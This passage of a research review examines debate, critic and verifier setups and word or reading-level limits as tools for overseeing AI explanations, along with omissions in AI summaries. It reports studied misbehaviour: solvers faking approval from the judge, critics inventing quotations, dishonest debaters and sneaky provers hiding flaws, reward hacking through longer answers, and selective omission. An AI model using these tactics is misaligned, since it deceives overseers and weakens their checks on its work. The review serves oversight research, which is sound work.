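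Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The overall change in consultancy was small because two large changes nearly cancelled out. When we combine the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. People with mainstream views were especially vulnerable. When a consultant argued against one of their correct beliefs, only 39.5% of their final answers were still correct.

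Carro and colleagues published a comparison of human and model judges in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. Each side had three turns of 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The improvement with debate looks large partly because the debate group happened to start well below 50% accuracy. The researchers had deliberately recruited many people with mistaken beliefs. If everyone in the group had guessed again at random, the average would have risen to about 50%, so the final accuracy of 57.6% is only a little better than guessing.

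Taken together, though, the experiments with human judges agree closely on how much debate adds:

| Experiment | Limit on each side | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters a turn; 1,500 for a consultant | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 150 words a turn; 300 for a consultant | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds | 60.0% | 70.1% |
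| Carro and colleagues | 100 words a turn, three turns | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Judges did about 9 or 10 percentage points better with debate in each experiment, although the experiments used very different questions and debaters. The first two teams doubled the consultant's word limit, so debate's advantage in their experiments did not come from giving the judge more to read.

The results for model judges vary much more. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief to adopt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All of them read speeches limited to 100 words, so the limit was not enough to protect the weakest judge.

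Part of the explanation may be that the larger models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little to tell them. Khan and colleagues hid the story from their judges, and their GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. When they gave a judge the same information as the debaters, debate generally did not help. Model judges can also do well on contested claims. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates correctly, about the same as people, and 78.5% when it played a particular participant and the debaters knew its views.

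### What verified quotes add

A length limit applies equally to accurate evidence and to empty assertion. A quotation check can tell the two apart, at least when there is a text to quote. In Khan and colleagues' system, a program searched the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and labelled the quotation verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

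The team then tested what the quotations contributed. GPT-4-Turbo judges were least accurate when they saw only the debaters' arguments, more accurate with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. The arguments helped whoever was defending the wrong answer, because they allowed that debater to put a misleading interpretation on genuine text. The same was true of consultants.

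This agrees with the earlier result from Parrish and colleagues, whose human judges also did best with excerpts and no arguments. The two experiments used different judges and rules, which makes the agreement more convincing. Together, the results suggest giving an AI a small word limit for its own argument and a separate, larger one for evidence that the judge can verify. Under a single limit, an AI has to choose between argument and evidence, and a dishonest one would probably cut the evidence first.

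Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. For example, a story may imply that a character is jealous without stating it. They also note that a capable model may have knowledge that is hard to cite. A genuine quotation can also mislead if the surrounding sentences change its meaning, as the writer defending Si's behaviour at the banquet showed.

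### What an opponent adds

In a debate, an opponent can supply the sentences that an argument leaves out. This matters most when the AI is persuasive, as another result from Khan and colleagues shows. They kept the word limits the same but had the AIs write several versions of each argument, in one case 32, and used the one that a separate model rated most persuasive. This selection made judges less accurate in consultancy, because it helped consultants most when they were wrong. It made judges more accurate in debate, because it helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

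An AI can become more misleading without writing more words, and a length limit does not prevent this. The benefit in debate may depend on the quotation system, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

The benefit of adding an opponent also depends on how often the AI argues for the truth (p). Consultancy's accuracy varies with p, but debate's does not, because a debate always includes both answers. In the COVID-19 experiment, people were right 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37% with an untruthful one, so consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy if the consultant argued for the truth in about 70% of cases. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest sessions were evenly split, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 86%. Judges might do better with a single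 AI that is right more often than this, though no opponent would challenge it when it was wrong.

An opponent is also useless if the judge learns nothing from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of right ones they rejected did not noticeably rise. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated what the critic had said and checked less often than it did without a critic. An overseer can use problems with known answers to test beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its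 objections.

Cooperation between the two AIs might reduce the judge's work further. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the AIs change their minds and asked them to identify the crux, the premise or step on which they disagreed. On expert-level questions, weaker model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. This is similar to a reading budget because the judge can concentrate on one point, however long the rest of the exchange is.

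However, much of the gain may come from the AIs settling the question themselves. When they agree, the judge is expected to accept their answer almost every time, including when both are wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs generally follow instructions and reason reliably, so their result does not show that the method would protect a judge from an AI trying to mislead. A dishonest AI could refuse to concede or name a crux that the judge is likely to get wrong.

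## Training AI systems under word limits

A model judge that favours the longer of two speeches gets some verdicts wrong. In most debate experiments the bias affects only those verdicts, because the debaters don't learn from them. In reinforcement learning, however, a model attempts the same problem several times, a judge scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write like its high-scoring attempts. Over many rounds, a judge's slight preference for long text can change how the model writes on all subjects.

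### Why training finds length early

In an invented example, a judge accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and each additional 100 words raises both rates by 5 percentage points. If a model is right 60% of the time, the judge accepts 58% of its answers. Raising the model's accuracy to 65% would increase that to 59.5%, but adding 100 words without improving accuracy would increase it to 63%. Accuracy would have to rise to about 77% to produce the same gain without the extra words.

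Adding words is also easy to learn because it works on every problem. Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their mathematics problems and found that skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

A word cap limits how much a model can gain by padding its answers. If the answers start at 100 words and the cap is 150, padding can add at most 2.5 points. Any further gain has to come from something else that the judge rewards, which may be correctness or may be another weakness in the judging.

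### Length bias in human feedback

Developers who train models on human feedback usually score answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict the answers people would prefer. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this method in three settings and found that the rise in reward came largely from longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that human feedback had seemed to bring. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned from the human ratings to give longer answers higher scores.

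*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a reward model trained to recognise helpful and harmless answers. Across 4,000 outputs, longer answers tended to get higher scores.

Some of this preference for longer answers is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate a thorough answer with evidence above a brief, vague one, and sometimes ask for detail. Removing the link between length and reward entirely could therefore penalise useful content, and nobody knows how strong the link should be.

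Corrections for length bias can also fail on unfamiliar data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested one on reward models whose developers had already tried to train the bias out. For one model, the correlation between length and score on unfamiliar data rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the correction. In two other tests, the correction made no clear difference. A word limit is cruder, but it doesn't require an estimate of the bias.

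Models can exploit more than length. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions and write programs. With an imperfect reward, the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the output was wrong. The team then tried a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or working programs. The models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. Even a developer who knows all the right answers can therefore end up with a model whose explanations are of little use to an overseer.

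### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Adding an opponent might make it harder for a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained small models to debate questions about stories. The trained debater won 67% of its debates against the average debater in the sample, and models quoted more evidence from the stories as training went on. They saw signs that the opponent discouraged this exploitation, but the judge did not yet seem to base its decisions on how well each debater refuted the other.

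The largest test of a word limit in training is the Google DeepMind experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. They used competition mathematics problems, which have known answers, so that they could see when the judge was wrong. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles:

1. As the solver, it reasoned privately and then wrote out a solution.
2. As the critic, it read the solution, reasoned privately, and wrote a critique.
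3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

The judge was frozen, so it never learned from its mistakes. When the team asked it to solve new problems itself, it got about 67% right. Neither the judge nor the training algorithm had access to the true answers.

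The team limited the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words but set no limit on the solution or the private reasoning. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to how many words it ran over. For example, if the penalty were 0.01 per extra word (an invented rate), a critic that ran 40 words over would lose 0.4, and the extra words would increase its total reward only if they won at least four more of the eight votes. If the penalty were too low, the critic could gain reward by exceeding the limit.

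The DeepMind researchers say the critic needs restraining more than the solver because it sees the solution first and can tailor its attack, while the solver has to write something that will survive whatever attack comes. This advantage helps explain why the critic won almost every debate in the early runs without a limit, where the solver's accuracy collapsed.

This collapse makes sense because the solver relies on reward to learn which attempts to imitate. If the judge rejects nearly everything, a correct solution earns about as little reward as a wrong one.

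### What the limit achieved

The table compares ways of training the solver. Accuracy is the share of correct final answers on problems the model had not trained on.

| Training method | Limit on visible text | Highest accuracy | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as reward kept rising |
| Judge alone, solution in numbered steps | Characters per step | Below the method above | Accuracy fell faster |
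| Judge and critic | None | Not given | Critic won almost every time and accuracy collapsed |
| Judge and critic | 50, 100 or 150 words per critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers instead of a judge | None | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate under a word limit closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The two-percentage-point difference is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

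The team considers it more important that accuracy stayed up. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot see when accuracy peaks and stop training then. Some of this stability may have come from slower learning, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates and used only half of each batch to train the solver. However, both players seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy still held after that.

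Without a critic, the solver learned to declare problems flawed, use authoritative language, and write comments in its solution as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained this impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one example, the solver gave a wrong answer to a problem about a secretary's pile of letters, then filled the rest of its solution with made-up approval from both the critic and the judge. The real judge accepted the solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial, although the judge itself had not changed.

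A word limit on the solution would have left less room for imagined approval from the judge, but it would not have prevented it. Another solver in the experiment did the same thing in four words, "The judge is convinced".

### What the limit cost

The three word limits gave similar results, but the team ran each only once with the standard prompt, so the experiment cannot show which is best. They also reported no results for limits between 150 words and unlimited length. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Problems may therefore start not far above 150 words, at least for this judge.

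Some important objections fit easily within a word limit. In a debate with a 100-word limit, the solver tried to find the smallest possible value of an expression and assumed that a sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic pointed out that at that value an equation had only one real solution, but the problem required three positive ones. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the answer.

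Kenton and colleagues nevertheless worry that subtle errors may need more explanation than the limit permits, and they would prefer a method, or a stronger judge, that allowed longer critiques without making the judge easier to exploit. In a related experiment, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth about each solution. The critic learned to do this slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for that. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

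Short critiques probably look more effective in mathematics than they would elsewhere, because one wrong line can invalidate a whole solution. A critic of a research plan might need to explain several weaknesses and how they combine. A judge would also find it harder to recognise persuasive but empty objections where there is no definite answer.

Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, developers would discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. The word limit therefore does not directly shorten the explanations users see. But if the limit causes the judge to miss errors, the solver may learn to make those errors.

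### A limit on the solution itself

The limit that worked applied to objections, whereas an overseer who caps an AI's explanations would be limiting the solver. The DeepMind team's one reported attempt at something like this went badly.

Kenton and colleagues told the solver to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check small pieces one at a time. They penalised the solver for breaking the format and used no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, as the solver learned to exploit the judge more severely. They speculate that keeping to the format took some of the model's capacity away from mathematics.

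This single negative result combines two changes, the numbering and the character limit. The team also did not limit the number of steps, so it did not test a depth cap. But the result counts against assuming that small pieces are automatically easier to judge. The solver could still put an unjustified claim in a short step, and a judge that checked each step superficially could still accept it.

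The team also tried to fix the problem by showing the judge two solutions and asking it to choose the better one, but the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than before. The judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness, and the competition rewarded solutions that appealed on those grounds.

### Short critiques that lie

To test a less capable overseer, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critics, still under a word limit, came to rely mostly on bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. They routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, sometimes in capital letters.

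An invented quotation can be very short, so a tighter word limit would be a poor defence against it. A program that searched the solution for an exact match, like the one Khan and colleagues used in their story debates, could catch an invented quotation of any length, but not a false claim about what a genuine line meant.

Allowing more text helped instead. When the team let the solver write a short rebuttal after the critique, the weakened judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had under the stronger judge with a single critique. The rebuttals were flawed, since the solver also used capital letters and accused the critic of bad faith, but they seem to have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. Preliminary runs with the stronger judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

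Asking the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Late in training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts, seldom conceding and often quibbling over the wording of the problem. Training rewarded them for winning, which outweighed the instruction to be honest.

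The same pressure can also help the overseer. The team told some solvers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. These solvers began with much lower accuracy than the others, but they gradually learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and their accuracy peaked at about the same level. In the opening example's terms, training raised p, the share of cases in which the AI argues for the truth, because getting the answer right was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test, since a model that had acquired dishonest goals through training might not drop them so easily.

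### When the judge is fooled but the solver improves

Training can still succeed when the judge is fooled. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and others, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with harsh, baseless critiques.

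The critics in the Wells experiment could write much more, up to 768 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 575 words, in each piece of text. The critic also always wrote last. In one version it wrote both before and after the solver's rebuttal, and it learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then condemn it once the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

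The solver could still learn because its reward depends on the difference between right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then nearly useless, but a correct solution is still two and a half times as likely to be accepted. In DeepMind's uncapped runs, the critic may have won so often that no useful difference remained.

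The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the word limit explains the better behaviour of DeepMind's judge. Wells and colleagues used different models and easier problems, most of which their solver could handle from the start. They also restricted the solver's private reasoning to the same 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave it something to learn on such easy problems. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the solver learning to reason within that limit.

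It is also uncertain whether a critic should be trained at all. Kenton and colleagues report that critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no better results than having no critic, and they conclude that training both together is essential. They also cite work by Gould and others, who approximated training by choosing the best of several responses and found that a round of criticism helped but that optimising the critic added little. If an untrained critic were good enough, developers would have less need for a word limit, because the critic would not have learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long text.

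Using several judges might also help. Carro and colleagues call the exploitation of judges in debate training an open challenge. They cite a result by Voudouris and others that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. A jury would help less with length if all its judges preferred long arguments.

### Rewarding explanations that are easy to check

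A developer could reward a model directly for writing explanations that a weaker judge can check, and let training determine their length. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using GPT-4-family models and grade-school mathematics problems.

The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate. Late in training, the model's accuracy dropped sharply because its solutions had reached the maximum length. This hard cutoff had not taught the model to shorten its solutions in time to prevent the drop. DeepMind instead penalized its critic for each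 excess word.

The alternative method trains two models in alternating rounds. A small verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct, using problems with known answers. A larger prover is then trained to write solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct. Its prompt assigns it either a helpful role, in which it is rewarded only if the solution is correct, or a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded only if the solution is incorrect. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the sneaky solutions, which makes it harder to fool.

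By the end of training, people could check the model's helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, although the model had become much better at solving the problems. It remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They set no word limit and, unlike DeepMind with its numbered steps, prescribed no format. The clearer structure developed because it helped the verifier.

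The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. It became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and it produced hard-to-read solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work, while a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

The method also trains a model to deceive skillfully. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound with a single small flaw, such as a wrong translation of the problem into an equation. People became worse at spotting these errors as training went on, though this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Because the same model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, a developer would need to be confident that it stayed in the helpful one.

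This approach separates padding from useful detail better than a fixed limit does, because an additional sentence is rewarded if it helps the verifier and is not penalized for its length. But it requires known answers to train the verifier and to reward each role. In a variant that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people did not clearly get better at judging its solutions. A word limit needs no known answers, so developers can use it on the tasks where they most need help with oversight, such as judging open-ended research.

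The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. They also warn that training a model's reasoning to look clear might teach it to hide its intentions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports a first test of the two-model approach. A separate translator rewrote a fixed solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check, which made them easier to follow without any loss of accuracy. The improvement in clarity is a qualitative judgment and has not yet been tested with human readers.

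A developer could give such a translator a word limit without restricting the solver's reasoning. The translator would then have to leave out some of that reasoning, so the developer would need to reward it for keeping the steps that could contain an error.

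## Tests of what AI leaves out when told to be brief

Identifying what a shorter explanation leaves out requires comparing it with the full version. Researchers have mostly done this with AI summaries of scientific papers, company reports and medical records, because the original text shows which qualifications the AI could have kept.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten AI models with the original texts. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek from 2023 to early 2025. The researchers counted a conclusion as generalized if it left out which people it covered or how many, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

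In one case, the original paper reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

The table shows the share of texts with a generalized conclusion among 100 medical journal abstracts and among the summaries of them by the four newer models that were given both prompts.

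| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Across all the abstracts, it roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Telling the model to work step by step made no clear difference. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice cut the odds by 76%.

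Experts generalized less often than the models when summarizing the same material. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in those from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that experts write for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ clearly from the original articles in this respect. Press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate, might not have done as well.

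Peters and Chin-Yee set no length limit, so their results show what models leave out by default, and a limit might make the omissions better or worse. Their test is also strict. It can count changing "was" to "is" as a generalization, though many readers would not be misled by that change. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and AI models interpret unqualified general statements differently, so the same sentence may mislead one judge and not another.

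### When a missing caveat changes the decision

A lost qualification matters most to an overseer if it changes the verdict. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using newer models and a fixed limit. GPT-5.4 mini condensed 300 sections of quarterly company filings into a set number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects looked bad, neutral or good.

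The summary led to a different judgment from the original in 31.5% of cases. Some of that is noise, because the models' judgments also changed 7.0% of the time when they read the original again. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the team added the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgments returned to the original. Adding the same number of random or routine facts reversed only 16% to 19% of them.

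Changing the instructions helped more than allowing more space. In a smaller test with limits from 5 to 40 bullet points, more space brought the models' confidence closer to what it had been with the full text, but their judgments still changed far more often than when they reread the full text. When the team told GPT-5.4 mini to keep the details needed to interpret each point, the share of changed judgments fell to 21.2% at almost the same length, which removed about two-fifths of the excess over rereading.

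The judges here were models, and a changed judgment is not necessarily worse. But Lee and colleagues also tested summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns, and its forecasts were less accurate with ordinary summaries than with the full documents.

### One finding at three lengths

This can happen to a single finding. Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI whether to buy a new wound dressing. The relevant finding comes from patients under 65, has an uncertainty range of one to eleven percentage points, and doesn't apply to people allergic to silver.

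| Words | Explanation | What is missing | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | "A trial compared a new silver dressing with the standard one in 900 adults recovering from surgery at two city hospitals. All were under 65 and otherwise healthy. Wound infections occurred in 20% of those who had the standard dressing and 14% of those who had the new one, a difference of six percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between one point and eleven points. At one point, the new dressing would probably not be worth its higher price. Nobody has yet tested it on older patients, whose skin heals more slowly. People who are allergic to silver should not use it, since three of them had severe reactions and needed a second operation." | Nothing | Buy a few for younger patients without the allergy, and wait for a larger trial |
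| 40 | "In a trial of 900 adults under 65, a new silver dressing cut wound infections from 20% to 14%. Nobody has tested it on older patients. People with silver allergies should not use it, because it can cause severe reactions." | Uncertainty range | Buy it for all younger patients without the allergy |
| 15 | "A trial found that a new silver dressing reduces wound infections after surgery by 30%." | All three | Buy it for everyone |

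The uncertainty range is cut first because it takes the most words to explain. It uses 30 of the 120 words, including the sentence about price that explains why the range matters to the manager. The 40-word version keeps both the sample limit and the exception with little loss. The 15-word version omits them too, and the manager might put the dressing on an 80-year-old or on someone it could seriously injure.

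The shortest version is still true, but it replaces "six percentage points" with "30%", a correct relative reduction that sounds larger. An AI that wanted the manager to reject the dressing could use the 15 words differently: "The new silver dressing can cause severe reactions. Nobody has tested it on older patients." Both versions are true and meet the cap, but they lead to opposite verdicts.

All three qualifications can fit into 15 words: "Silver dressing: wound infections fell six points (range 1–11), under-65s only. Dangerous with silver allergy." A statistician could use this, but a manager who doesn't know what the range refers to would learn little from it, even though the text includes every qualification.

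### Brief answers to misleading questions

Telling an AI to be brief can also make it repeat a falsehood it would otherwise have corrected. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions based on satirical stories. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won an election. No country had planned this, so a good answer had to reject the question. Some prompts asked for a brief answer, and others did not mention length.

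Eleven of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. But a rejection can be as short as "No such plan exists. The story is satire." The models may have treated "answer briefly" as an instruction to supply the fact requested. If so, a prompt that explicitly allowed them to dispute the question might remove much of the harm.

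The size of the effect is uncertain. Judging by the reported counts, each question seems to have come with only one kind of instruction, so the brief and neutral groups would have contained different questions, and one group may have been harder. Three of the tested models also scored all the answers, including their own. All 17 models were of an older type that did not reason before answering. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), a later update by Giskard, the company behind the benchmark, covers reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It reports that reasoning gave no clear advantage against subtle false premises, but it does not repeat the comparison between brief and neutral instructions.

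*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the opposite effect. Limiting large models to fewer than 50 words on mathematics problems, and 10 on reading comprehension, raised their overall accuracy by 26 percentage points. Hakim thinks long answers give large models more chances to make errors. However, he tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because small models did better on them than large ones. Almost any change to the prompt might improve results on problems chosen partly for the large models' failures. Even on these problems, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension, where the answer may depend on combining several sentences.

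Tests that count only false statements miss omissions and can make short answers look better than they are. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a model judge scored how well answers were supported by the documents provided. Concise answers scored 0.82 and verbose ones 0.64, but the verbose answers scored higher after a statistical adjustment for length. The concise answers had scored well partly because they made fewer claims. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no false or distorted statements in 150 answers about cancer papers, 75 each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models often left out information that experts had included.

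### Easier words

A reading-level cap doesn't limit how much the AI writes, so it should remove less information than a length cap. The medical evidence is mostly consistent with this, at least for strong models. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, specialists scored leaflets about uncommon eye diseases written by ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. At a seventh-grade reading level, the leaflets averaged between 3.8 and 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, not significantly different from leaflets with no set level. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* tested newer models on patients' eye questions. Controlling the reading level had little effect on the accuracy of GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, but a small open model did worse, especially under explicit limits.

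An average score can hide an important omission. The specialists who reviewed the seventh-grade leaflets most often criticized them for leaving out long-term monitoring. A patient who never learns about follow-up appointments could be worse off than one who has to look up a few words, even if the rest of the leaflet is complete.

The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the reading level. In *Artificial intelligence-simplified information to advance reproductive genetic literacy and health equity*, 30 experts rated the completeness of simplified texts by older models, and average scores ranged from 3.0 for Gemini to 4.2 for GPT-4. *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education* found that, of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the text that was easiest to read, and that text was among the least complete. The models differ in many other ways,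 so this comparison doesn't show that simple wording caused the omissions.

*Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that models consistently made leaflets easier to read but often failed to reach the requested grade level. A tight length cap can make that level harder to reach. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short AI summaries of scientific papers can be less readable than the original abstracts. An overseer who caps both length and reading level therefore leaves the AI few options except to drop content.

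### Too little space or a poor choice

Some loss is unavoidable when an AI shortens an explanation. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) defines the minimum length a summary needs to keep average loss to a given level, and proves that no method of summarizing can produce shorter summaries at that level. Any loss beyond what the length makes unavoidable comes from how the AI uses the space it has.

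Current models seem to leave out much more than brevity requires. *MaxIM* (2026) trained a model to write informative summaries of scientific papers and tested them by how many questions a reader could answer. Its 100-token summaries (roughly 75 words) scored 34.3%, compared with 31.3% for summaries nearly five times as long from a model that was only prompted. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with a reward for factual accuracy. The number of claims in each biography the model wrote fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Both results suggest that a developer who can train the model may lose much less information when shortening text than one who only sets a word limit.

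The form of a qualification also affects whether a model keeps it when shortening a text. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had models compress eight notes into a total of 25 or 12 words. Each test claim carried the same warning about its reliability, either in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)", or in a labelled field for certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 30% of the labelled warnings and 14% of the bracketed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 56% and 41%. Padding the bracketed version did not help. At 25 words, Haiku stated 28% of the bracketed claims as plain facts, compared with 11% of the labelled ones.

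In all these tests, the models were trying to do the task, or at least had not been told to mislead. An AI that selects facts to win approval could leave out the same things and blame the tight word limit. The overseer can partly check this by allowing more words. Suppose the AI left out the allergy when limited to 15 words. If the cause was lack of space, it should mention the allergy when given 40. If it uses the extra words to praise the dressing instead, the limit doesn't explain the omission.

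This still would not prove intent. Lee and colleagues found that summaries by different models pushed judgments in different directions, and any two models led to the same judgment on only about three in four filings. A summary can therefore steer a judge simply because of the tendencies of the model that wrote it. Whether or not the steering is intended, someone has to compare the summary with the source to protect the judge from it.

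### Short statements with detail on request

Supporters of caps can reply that the AI could give a short statement first and keep the full explanation for anyone who asks. This has an advantage over one medium-length text because the AI can fit the full explanation to the judge's question. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) compared ways of cutting documents to about a quarter of their length. A general compressor that was not given the question kept 20% to 24% of the information needed to answer it, while a method that selected sentences by type kept 49% to 96%.

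A layered explanation works only if the judge knows there is something to ask about. Nothing in "reduces wound infections after surgery by 30%" would prompt a manager to ask about silver. In one of the earlier experiments on checking AI answers, people also asked fewer follow-up questions after seeing an explanation. A manager who orders the dressings after reading only the first layer will miss the warning in the second.

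A partial remedy is to state in the first layer what has been left out. Adding "Limits apply: age, allergy, uncertain benefit" to the 15-word version adds only six words and gives the manager three questions to ask. An overseer could require every short answer to include labelled lines for the sample, the uncertainty and the exceptions, which would also give the AI less freedom to choose which qualifications to mention. Kwon's results give some support for the labels, but they come from models reading compressed notes. A dishonest AI could also still write "none" under exceptions.

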